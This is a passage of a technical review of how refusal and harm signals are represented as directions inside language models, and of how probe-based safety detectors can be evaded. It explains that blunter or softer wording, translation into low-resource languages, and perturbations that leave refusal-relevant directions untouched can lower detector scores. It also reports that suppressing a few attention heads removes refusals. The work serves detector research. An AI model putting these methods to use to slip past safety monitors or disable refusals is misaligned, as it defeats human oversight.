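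Defences that choose directions by contrast, by effect on behaviour or by sensitivity are less exposed to this problem. In SafeAnchor, for example, which works on weights, Guo and colleagues use 500 examples of refused harmful requests and answered benign ones to estimate which parameter changes most affect the probability of those responses. They do this with the empirical Fisher information, the average outer product of each gradient with itself. Its leading eigenvectors define the safety subspace, and later training on medicine, law and code mostly avoids changes inside it.

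After all three rounds of training, the composite safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Average performance on the three specialist subjects was almost the same, at 62.7 and 61.4 respectively. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the safety score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 82.6 with SafeAnchor. These results suggest that a model can learn new subjects while largely avoiding directions to which its safe responses are sensitive. But SafeAnchor also penalises changes in the model's responses to the safety examples and retrains on those examples if refusals drop too far, so the projection does not account for the whole gain.

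## Testing which directions cause behaviour

A linear detector works when harmful and benign activations lie far apart along its direction, relative to their spread. A direction controls behaviour for a different reason, which is that later layers respond to changes along it. Let $m(h)$ be a number that summarises the behaviour, such as the score of a refusing first word minus the score of a compliant one, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the activation. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a unit vector $d$ then gives

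$$m(h+\alpha d) - m(h) \approx \alpha\, g\cdot d$$

The class averages and covariances that decide how well $d$ detects do not appear in this formula.

Suppose harmful prompts have activations near (1, 1), benign prompts have activations near (0, 0), and the later layers use only the second number. Either number is enough to separate harmful prompts from benign ones perfectly, but changing the first has no effect on the model's answer. The difference in means, which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1, also separates them perfectly, and moving activations along it has 71% of the effect of moving them the same distance along the second axis. Studying the activations alone could not show that these three directions differ in their effect on the answer.

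### The intervention test

To test whether a direction is causal, researchers change activations along it and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. They can add a multiple of the direction, as steering does, or remove the activation's component along it, which is often called ablation:

$$h' = h - (d\cdot h)\,d$$

Adding the direction tests whether more of it is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing it tests whether the model depends on it. The results can differ because, if a model draws the same information from two places, its behaviour may barely change when one is removed.

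A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so researchers should repeat the intervention with random directions of equal length. Random directions mostly point along axes where activations hardly vary, and may have little effect on later layers for that reason alone. A second control therefore uses meaningful directions unrelated to the behaviour. When the intervention removes a direction, the controls should also remove a similar amount of the activation, since a random direction usually contains very little of it. Finally, the intervention must leave the model's other abilities intact, because a vector that makes the model produce gibberish would also stop it from answering harmful requests, even if the vector had nothing to do with refusal.

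Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, ran this test on Gemma 2-2B-it, beginning with a formatting habit. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped its output in code-fence marks. The model scores each token by multiplying that token's vector in the output weights by the final activation. They subtracted the fence mark's vector from the opening brace's vector to get a candidate direction that favours unfenced output. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the fences from all answers to a set of 32 arithmetic questions, and the answers remained valid and correct. None of 100 random directions affected the fences, so the share of random directions that would work is probably below 3%. Ten directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens also had no effect. The successful direction also detected fenced output almost perfectly.

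Steering along a direction can change how a model judges a conversation while barely changing its replies, so the result of a test depends on which behaviour is measured. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the effect in two ways. The steered model answered a yes-or-no question about whether a transcript showed the behaviour, and another model scored the steered model's replies from 1 to 10. One behaviour was high-stakes awareness, the recognition that a conversation could have serious consequences. On conversations unlike the training data, steering at double strength moved the yes-or-no judgement by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes transcripts, but raised the reply score only from 1.67 to 2.38.

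Bajwa and Poesio also compared the same directions as detectors and as steering vectors. For deception and high-stakes awareness, logistic regression detected best on new kinds of data, while the difference in means moved the yes-or-no judgement most. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), a last-token difference in means detected best (AUROC 0.879), and a logistic probe with learned token weights steered best. They never steered with the last-token direction, so the reversed pattern for sycophancy may reflect which vectors they tried.

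Their method of equalising the pushes may also have favoured the difference in means. They scaled each vector so that adding one unit of it would move the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it, measured along that vector's direction. A direction 60 degrees from the difference in means would therefore get a push half as long as the difference in means would, and would have less effect for that reason. Comparisons between steering vectors should also report results with vectors of equal length.

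### Perfect detection of invented entities

The main experiment by Galeone and colleagues tests fabrication, not compliance with harmful requests. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. The model made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about invented entities, yet from layer 5 onwards a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. The output of a single attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, so the signal probably reflects more than the odd spelling of made-up names.

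They then built two directions from the output weights. The detection direction contrasts cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusal direction contrasts words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A second detection direction, the difference between the mean activations for invented and real entities, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. It detected invented entities perfectly, but adding it made the model fabricate more.

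The cosine between the two output-weight directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2-2B, it was 0.1197 before instruction tuning and 0.1200 after. Galeone and colleagues note that two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and they treat the small positive value as a stable property of language models.

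That stability may come largely from the word lists, which were the same for every model. The word "I" is on the favoured side of both directions, "The" is on the disfavoured side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. The detection direction averages five words on each side and the refusal direction averages four. If the token vectors were equally long and otherwise unrelated, apart from a component common to them all, the shared words alone would give a cosine of

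$$\frac{\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{\frac{10}{25}}\,\sqrt{\frac{8}{16}}} \approx 0.11$$

This is only a rough baseline, because real token vectors are related to each other, but it is very close to the 0.12 in Gemma. Repeating the measurement with lists that share no words would show how much overlap remains.

"Detection" and "control" are also less distinct than the cosine suggests. Adding the output-weight detection direction cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40% on 100 invented entities and caused no false refusals on 50 real ones. In a smaller test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of questions without steering, 85% with the detection direction, and 80% with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it. Rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal raised the rate to 90%, one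 question more than the detection direction alone.

On a harder set of questions, the same mixture raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. It caused one false refusal in 55 questions about real entities. The comparison was with no intervention, so it shows that the mixture works but not whether it works better than either direction alone.

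Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine did not predict how steerable a behaviour is, though they had hoped it would. For the JSON habit, steering worked every time, even though the difference in means between fenced and unfenced activations was almost perpendicular to the direction that removed the fences. The cosine therefore made formatting look as unsteerable as fabrication. Formatting had appeared aligned because a single vector was used as both detector and control. Behaviour also differed greatly at similar cosines, with Llama-3.2-1B refusing every question about an invented entity despite a cosine of only 0.20.

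They propose instead checking whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The direction's AUROC was close to 1 for formatting and about 0.7 for fabrication, but two behaviours are too few to establish a rule. The negative result about the cosine is more secure, because one clear counterexample can refute a general claim and because Ong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about side effects with many more behaviours.

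### Probes that rely on inert directions

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* does not establish why an accurate detector should point away from what the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* gives one reason, which applies to probes that predict a number by linear regression. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of prompts. The ridge penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights and is zero in ordinary regression. A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about $\sigma_f/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, which grows as the component's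 variance shrinks.

With 8,000 prompts and a target of variance 1, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 would typically get a weight of about 1.1, while a useful component with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target would get 0.3. A penalty of 10,000 reduces these weights to about 0.0001 and 0.13, so the useful component then has the larger weight.

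The paper tested this on Llama-2-7B, using probes for the birth years of 8,000 people. The intervention replaced one person's component along the probe direction with another person's. If the model used that direction for birth years, its predicted decade should have moved towards the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the best penalised probe. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction directly on the results of such swaps, reduced the error to 6.4. The unpenalised probe was 85 degrees from this trained direction, and the best penalised probe was 26 degrees from it. Even the trained direction left about half of the original error, so none of the three directions fully controls the predicted decade.

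Testing a probe on new data only sometimes reveals this fault. On held-out people, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the penalised probe's barely changed. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than the penalised one on held-out data, yet its direction had almost no effect on the output. An attacker might be able to change activations along such a direction without changing the model's answer, which matters for detectors that face adversarial inputs.

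Harm detectors usually predict a yes-or-no label with logistic regression, which the theory does not cover. In linear regression on such a label, the weights point along Fisher's discriminant when there is no penalty, and along the covariance with the label, which is the difference in means, when the penalty is very large. Increasing the penalty thus moves the probe from a direction that discounts high-variance axes to one that ignores variance. This may help explain why the difference in means often detects less well but steers better. The largest penalty is not necessarily best, since the intervention error for birth years rose again when the penalty became too strong.

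### Breaking a probe into features

A probe direction can also be causal as a whole while the components that most resemble it have little effect. Researchers can look for such components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

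In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a dictionary of 16,384 features to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked the model to judge factual statements true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. Their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's entire direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction was causal.

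They then ranked features by alignment with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, and separately by the size of the gradient of the model's true-or-false score with respect to each feature's strength, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that feature. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features chosen in different ways. The last column is the relative change in the probe's score.

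| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

In the comparison that included the full direction, removing the most aligned features changed 6.8% of answers, just over a third of the full direction's effect. This removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings. A smaller disturbance to the activation therefore cannot explain the most aligned features' weaker effect on answers.

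Alignment is a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is, and a perfectly aligned feature that never fires contributes nothing. The gradient has a similar weakness. It measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature, but removing a feature that is barely active changes almost nothing, even if its gradient is large. The features in the first row of the table combine alignment with activity, and they had nearly the same effect as the full direction. The probe helped identify causes once Tiwari and colleagues took the activations into account.

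The main check on coherence was whether the model still answered "True" or "False", which it did after every removal. This check is narrow, because a model guessing at random could also pass. Across 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features evidently push the model towards saying "True", which is different from making it honest.

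The shared features' effects were also not additive. Removing 96 of them changed 31% of answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones had the opposite effect. The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary, so its percentages may not apply to harm or refusal.

### Optimised directions and refusal cones

The methods for finding causal directions have different weaknesses. Using output weights requires no prompts, but it measures only a direction's immediate effect on the next word, not its effect through later layers. Training on swaps requires knowing the correct output after each swap, which is possible for birth years but much harder for a refusal. Gradient optimisation can work with any behaviour a researcher can score, but it may find directions that the model never uses on ordinary prompts.

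Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient optimisation to search for refusal directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should reduce refusal of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones unchanged. A separate term in the objective penalises changes in the model's output on harmless prompts, so the search itself accounts for side effects.

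The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, and had smaller side effects. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 without intervention. Removing the difference in means lowered the score to 47.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it to 51.4. Across seven models, the drop in score was on average 40% smaller with the optimised direction. On XSTest, the optimised direction also led to more refusals of harmful requests at the same rate of refusing harmless ones. Directions that control the same behaviour in the same model can therefore have different side effects.

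They next looked for whole sets of refusal directions. For perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, a cone consists of the combinations with no negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The coefficients cannot be negative because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues trained the cone's edges together with random directions drawn from inside it, then tested 256 new directions from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the dimension grew, especially in small models. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations can hold more distinct directions.

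Two directions along the edges of a cone are perpendicular, yet both control refusal, so a vector with a low cosine to one refusal direction may still affect refusal. Principal angles can overstate overlap because they treat the cone as a full subspace. A five-dimensional cone covers only 1/32 of the directions in the subspace it spans, so a benign direction could lie inside that subspace but outside the cone, and an MSO score would still count this as complete overlap.

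### Perpendicular directions that interact

Removing one direction from an activation does not change its component along a perpendicular direction at that layer, but it can change that component after the next layer. Suppose an activation has two components, and a layer adds half of the first to the second whenever the first is positive. The layer changes (2, 1) to (2, 2). If a researcher removes the first direction before this layer, the activation becomes (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the second component ends at 1 instead of 2.

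A linear layer can also mix directions this way. Non-linearity makes the influence depend on the prompt. For example, when the activation is (−2, 1), the layer adds nothing, and removing the first direction doesn't change the second number.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed this interaction between the difference in means and a refusal direction they had optimised to be perpendicular to it. On 128 harmful instructions, they removed one direction throughout the model and measured the cosine between the other direction and the last token's activation at each layer. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

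They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer $l$ in the set,

$$\cos(h^l, u) = \cos(h^l_{-v}, u) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h^l, v) = \cos(h^l_{-u}, v)$$

Here $h^l_{-v}$ is the activation in a run that removes $v$ at every layer. The cosines can almost never be exactly equal, because removing $v$ also shortens the activation. If $v$ accounted for 10% of the activation's squared length, removing it would raise the activation's cosine with an unaffected direction by about 5%. The search therefore adds a penalty on the squared differences between the cosines.

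With this penalty, they found a refusal direction nearly independent of the difference in means, and then several more, each nearly independent of all the earlier ones. Each reduced refusal more than a random direction did, though the later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as more of these directions were removed together, and with four or more it was larger than the effect of removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain.

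This is good evidence for more than one refusal mechanism, but the definition covers only how strongly the activations express each direction. Two directions could satisfy it and still have unexpected combined effects on the model's output. The search also used the same target responses for every direction, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

Directions found by optimisation might be ones that no real prompt can affect. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG, an automated attack, to create adversarial inputs that weakened the first independent direction. These inputs produced harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself did, so text can influence at least this direction.

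### Different vectors, similar circuits

Two steering vectors can also have much the same effect despite a low cosine. Suppose two vectors of equal length each lie 60 degrees from the gradient $g$, and their components perpendicular to $g$ are also perpendicular to each other. Each vector has half the immediate effect of an equally long push along $g$, so their immediate effects are identical, but the cosine between them is only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

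Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B (*What Drives Representation Steering?*, 2026). They compared three refusal vectors at the same layer of each model: a difference in means, a vector trained on example responses, and a vector trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42.

For each vector they identified a circuit, the set of connections between model components that carries its effect. Let $m(C)$ be the score that favours the steered response when only the connections in $C$ carry the effect of steering. With $M$ for all connections and $\emptyset$ for none, the circuit's faithfulness is

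$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

For the difference-in-means vector, roughly 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. For any two of the vectors, the larger circuit contained about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the overlapping circuits had the same function by steering with each vector through the circuits found for the other two. This preserved most of the steering effect, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of it. The three vectors therefore acted through largely interchangeable connections, despite their low cosine similarities.

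Within these circuits, the vectors mostly changed the information that attention passes between tokens, and hardly changed which tokens attend to which. Freezing the attention pattern reduced steering performance by 8.8% on average, while freezing the information it carries reduced it by 64%. Setting 85% to 96% of each vector's entries to zero, chosen by their measured effect, preserved most of the steering. The remaining entries overlapped across methods more than expected by chance. A cosine over all the entries therefore gives weight to many that contribute little to refusal.

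These results are compatible with the independent refusal directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues also found in Gemma 2 2B. A single attention head can carry several signals along different directions, so two vectors can use the same connections without either one changing how strongly the activations express the other. Cheng and colleagues also did not select their vectors for independence. They tested refusal at one layer per model, and it is not known whether the circuits would still coincide for vectors applied at different layers or for the independent directions.

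## What the angle implies for detectors facing adversarial inputs

If a detector reads a direction that barely affects the model's answers, an attacker may be able to lower the detector's score and still get the harmful answer. In a simple linear model, the angle between the detector's direction and the directions that cause the answer limits how far the attacker can lower it.

### A worst-case bound

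The linear model is an illustration that no real network fits exactly. Suppose a detector with unit weight vector $w$ flags an activation $h$ when $w\cdot h$ exceeds a threshold $t$, so a flagged harmful activation has margin $m = w\cdot h - t$. Let $C$ be the causal subspace, the directions on which the harmful answer depends. Suppose also that an adversarial input changes the activation by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ that is perpendicular to $C$, so the harmful answer stays the same.

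The weights split into a part inside $C$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$w = w_C + w_\perp, \qquad \lVert w_C\rVert = \cos\theta, \qquad \lVert w_\perp\rVert = \sin\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the nearest direction in $C$. The score changes by $w_\perp\cdot\delta$, because $\delta$ is perpendicular to $w_C$. It can therefore fall by at most $\varepsilon\sin\theta$, and the flag is safe whenever

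$$m > \varepsilon\sin\theta$$

With a margin of 2 and changes of length up to 5, the score of a detector 20 degrees from $C$ can fall by at most 1.71, so the flag holds. At 83 degrees, the angle between the detection and refusal directions in Gemma 2-2B, the score can fall by 4.96, which is enough to remove the flag. The flag is sure to hold only if the angle is below 23.6 degrees, which means that at least 84% of the detector's squared length is inside $C$. Even the best penalised birth-year probe, 26 degrees from the trained causal direction, would slightly exceed that limit.

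Causally inert directions with large probe weights, which *Pretty Linear Liars* calls "dead weight", contribute to $w_\perp$. Sampling error in the detector also contributes. Correcting the angle for that error would be a mistake here, because the deployed detector uses the noisy estimated weights, so the noise is a real weakness. If a detector's estimated direction lies 55 degrees from a true direction inside a small $C$, its score can fall by about 4.1, however good the true direction is.

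The angle stops mattering once the margin exceeds $\varepsilon$, since even a perpendicular detector is then safe. A developer can increase every margin by lowering the threshold, but this causes more false alarms. AUROC does not measure the margin at a fixed threshold. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained harm probes on intact models and applied them unchanged after fine-tuning had compromised the models. Across 72 test conditions, the AUROC was still 0.750 to 0.995, but accuracy at the original threshold was at most 60% in 49 of them. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts gave accuracies from 45% to 97%, so it did not reliably fix the problem. That attack changed the model's weights, but an adversarial input could also shift scores past a threshold without changing their ranking much.

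### Where the assumptions can fail

For a linear probe, the formula for the change in score is exact. The bound also assumes that changes outside $C$ do not affect the answer, which is doubtful because the later layers are non-linear and can mix perpendicular directions. Such a change might spoil the harmful answer, which would make the detector safer than the bound suggests. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) derives bounds for a toy linear classifier and states that they do not directly carry over to its non-linear detector.

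*SteerCheck* (2026) offers some evidence about proportionality by comparing the effects of 960 steering directions with their cosine to an extracted steering vector. If effect were proportional to cosine, raising the cosine from 0 to 0.30 would add 30% of the vector's effect, and going from 0.30 to 1 would add the other 70%. Instead, the first step added 44 percentage points and the second added only 27. But each push was scaled to change the model's output probabilities by the same amount, so directions with weak effects probably got longer pushes, which would flatten the curve. The paper also calls the relation descriptive rather than causal.

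The bound also assumes that real inputs can produce any $\delta$ perpendicular to $C$, but there may be no prompt that produces the worst one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random change of length 5 typically moves the score by only about 0.08. A large angle therefore shows that the score could fall a long way, but whether it does depends on the inputs attackers can find.

Inputs can move activations without any change to the harmful request. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack text fixed and varied context unrelated to safety. Across contexts, average projections from a probe trained to predict whether individual jailbreaks would succeed correlated at 0.94 with attack success. This result describes the position of activations along one axis, not the angle between two directions, and the paper does not claim that the axis plays a causal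 role.

The margin $m$ is easier to estimate than $\varepsilon$. *TrajGuard* (2026) models malicious activations as a region at each layer and estimates the smallest shift that would move jailbreak activations out of it, which is a measured counterpart of $m$. Estimating $\varepsilon$ would require collecting many versions of the same harmful request that still get a harmful answer and measuring how far apart their activations are.

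The bound also depends on whether $C$ is complete. If researchers have found one causal direction and the model uses five, the missing four also constrain the attacker. Adding them to $C$ can only reduce $\theta$, so an incomplete $C$ makes a detector look weaker than it is. Adding directions that have no effect on the answer can make the detector look stronger than it is, and a $C$ that filled the whole space would make every detector look perfect.

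Finally, an attack might change the activation inside $C$ and still obtain a harmful answer in some other way. The bound doesn't cover this case, and the score could fall by up to $\varepsilon$ at any angle.

If the model would refuse a request, a jailbreak has to weaken that refusal, which means changing the activation along the refusal directions. Suppose it must move the activation 3 units against a refusal direction that has a cosine of 0.8 with the detector's direction $w$. This move alone lowers the score by 2.4, which is enough to erase a margin of 2. Closeness to the refusal direction therefore makes a detector easier to evade, so for a detector meant to catch jailbreaks, $C$ should contain the directions that determine the content of a harmful answer.

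### Harm directions across languages

Translation is a simple way to change a prompt's form while keeping its meaning. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compares harm directions across 18 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. It pairs 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench with harmless versions of similar length and structure, and groups the languages into four tiers by how much training data exists for them. English is in Tier 1, and Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic are in Tier 4.

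Logistic-regression probes were trained for each language and layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using activations at the end of the chat template. The probe weights defined a harmfulness subspace of at most two dimensions. The first principal angle between the English subspace and those of the other languages was 40 to 65 degrees in Tier 1, depending on the model, and about 85 to 90 degrees in Tier 4. Attack success also rose. In Llama, translated prompts succeeded about 8% of the time in Tier 1 and more than 70% of the time in Tiers 3 and 4.

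This angle is between two harm subspaces, while the $\theta$ of the bound is between a detector and a causal subspace. The angle between harm subspaces would matter for a detector trained only on English. If harmful and harmless prompts in another language are a distance $L$ apart, along a direction at angle $\varphi$ to $w$, the detector's scores for them differ by only $L\cos\varphi$. The detector would keep 77% of the separation at 40 degrees, 42% at 65 degrees and 5% at 87 degrees.

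Ifebi and colleagues came closest to testing this with a refusal direction based on English activations. For Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along this direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in the other languages. The corresponding figures were 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. In Tier 4, the gap was close to zero. The procedure that optimised this direction also rewarded a large gap in the other languages, so a detector fitted only to English might do worse.

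Across models, the angles predict attack success poorly. Qwen had the smallest angles, but Aya had the lowest success rate for translated Tier 4 prompts, at about 35%, compared with 55% for Qwen and nearly 80% for Llama. Evidence is mixed for the proposed mechanism, in which a harm signal too weakly aligned with the refusal direction fails to trigger refusal. In Aya and Llama, languages with a stronger harm signal had a weaker refusal signal (correlations of −0.79 and −0.68), but in Qwen they had a stronger one (0.53). Ifebi and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

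The success rates may overstate how often the attacks worked. An attack counted as successful if a classifier did not label the response a refusal after machine translation back into English. A harmless response from a model that misunderstood a request in Guaraní would therefore have counted as a success, and misunderstandings are most likely in the languages with the least data.

#### Could sampling error explain the angles?

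Sampling error could explain much of the pattern. In the earlier example, with a true difference of length 10 and a total variance of 10,000, two independent estimates from 385 prompts per class would lie about 49 degrees apart, which is within the Tier 1 range.

The rise across tiers could also appear without any rotation. Suppose the harm direction is identical in every language, but the gap between harmful and harmless prompts shrinks where the model understands the language less well:

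| Length of the true difference in the second language | Expected angle to the English estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49° |
| 3 | 72° |
| 1 | 84° |

Ifebi and colleagues found that separation weakened in the lower tiers. In the late layers, probes for Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance. The weights of a probe that performs this poorly are mostly noise, so they should be nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction.

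These calculations use invented variances and differences in means, whereas the study used trained probes. Translations of the same 385 pairs also share some of their sampling error, which would make the angles smaller. The study reports neither an angle between two halves of the English data nor a random baseline, so the size of the artefact is unknown. It cites earlier work that found refusal directions almost parallel across languages, which suggests the choice of direction and estimator matters.

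A few hundred prompts can be enough to fit a stable direction. In the wording study below, directions fitted to separate halves of 647 requests had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, which is an angle of less than 4 degrees. That study averaged the shift between two versions of the same request, so much of the variation between requests cancelled out. Ifebi and colleagues had matched pairs and could check their angles the same way.

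A developer could fix the problem by training a detector on each language if the harm direction really rotates, but those detectors would also struggle if the signal is weak. Under either explanation, non-refusals still rose, which Ifebi and colleagues measured separately from the angles.

### Explicit wording as a stand-in for harm

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that detectors respond to something other than harm. Language models worded each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness (indirect, direct and blunt) and checked that the intent stayed the same. Two people confirmed this on a sample of 100. The main target was Gemma-4-31B-IT, which is larger than most models in this literature.

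Gemma answered 12 of the requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. A request counted as answered if at least one of eight attempts succeeded. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two automated graders judged each answer against the original request and agreed that at least one was harmful.

Karne then tested seven detectors, each with a threshold that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. The first four in the table use only the text, and the last three use Gemma's activations. The middle columns give results for the indirect wording.

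| Detector | AUROC | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests it answered | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

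The two activation probes had AUROCs above 0.9 but caught only about a fifth of the harmful requests that Gemma answered, which are the ones where a detector adds protection. Combining detectors hardly helped because they tended to miss the same requests. Some pairs flagged any request that either detector flagged, with a limit of 1% of harmless prompts flagged in total. None of these pairs beat the best single detector.

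In the same study, Latent Guard's threshold corresponds to a harmfulness score 2.1 standard deviations above the average benign prompt. Blunt requests that Gemma refused averaged 4.9, which is 2.8 above the threshold. Ordinary rewording lowered scores by more than that margin: the 344 requests scored an average of 3.8 lower in the softer wording that Gemma answered than in the blunt wording. Lowering the threshold until it flagged 10% of harmless prompts still left half of the answered indirect requests below it.

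To find out whether explicitness caused a detector's verdict, Karne steered Qwen3Guard, a text classifier that is itself a language model. The explicitness direction was the average activation shift from indirect to blunt wording, fitted on half of the requests and tested on the other half. The text did not change. The table gives the share of answered indirect requests that the guard flagged, at half the average shift and at the full shift:

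| Direction added | None | Half shift | Full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 26% | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness, harm direction removed | 26% | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness, from harmless requests only | 26% | 70% | 96% |
| Random, same length | 26% | 28% | 26% |

At half strength, about half of the effect remained after Karne removed the component along the guard's harm direction. The direction fitted to harmless requests, which cannot have come from differences in harmful intent, was nearly as effective. The guard therefore treats blunt wording as evidence of harm. Karne acknowledges that removing one difference-in-means direction does not remove all information about harm. The test also covered only one guard. Karne did not steer the activation probes, so the evidence about them comes only from their scores on reworded requests.

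Retraining the guard corrected much of this. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels, which raised the share of answered indirect requests it caught from 24% to 98% on held-out data. But the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. A wording style that appears under only one label becomes a confound, as the full stop did in AdvBench. Adding harmless requests at all three levels lowered that rate to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests. However, false alarms on harmless prompts containing alarming words rose from 0.4% to 9.4%.

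### Harm signals that persist under attack

The softer wording lowered both the harmfulness and refusal scores, but some jailbreaks leave more of the internal signal intact. Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. From about 10,000 attack samples, they kept only pairs in which the model refused the original request but answered the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

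Yin and colleagues traced a refusal direction back through the attention heads and measured each head's contribution to it. Attacks suppressed one group of heads, mostly in the early layers, and made a second group in the middle layers more active. Suppressing eight heads from the first group made Llama 3 comply with 95% of requests it normally refused, compared with 4% for suppressing 21 random heads. They conclude that suppressing these heads is sufficient for harmful behaviour, but do not claim that it is the only way to produce it.

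The signal in the middle layers was weaker in successful attacks but still present. In Llama 2, the average strength was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 for successful attacks, a drop of 44%. In Llama 3, it fell by 28%, from 0.0086 to 0.0062. These averages use absolute values, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal raises them as much as one that pushes equally strongly towards it. The comparison also includes no benign prompts, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.222 is specific to harm.

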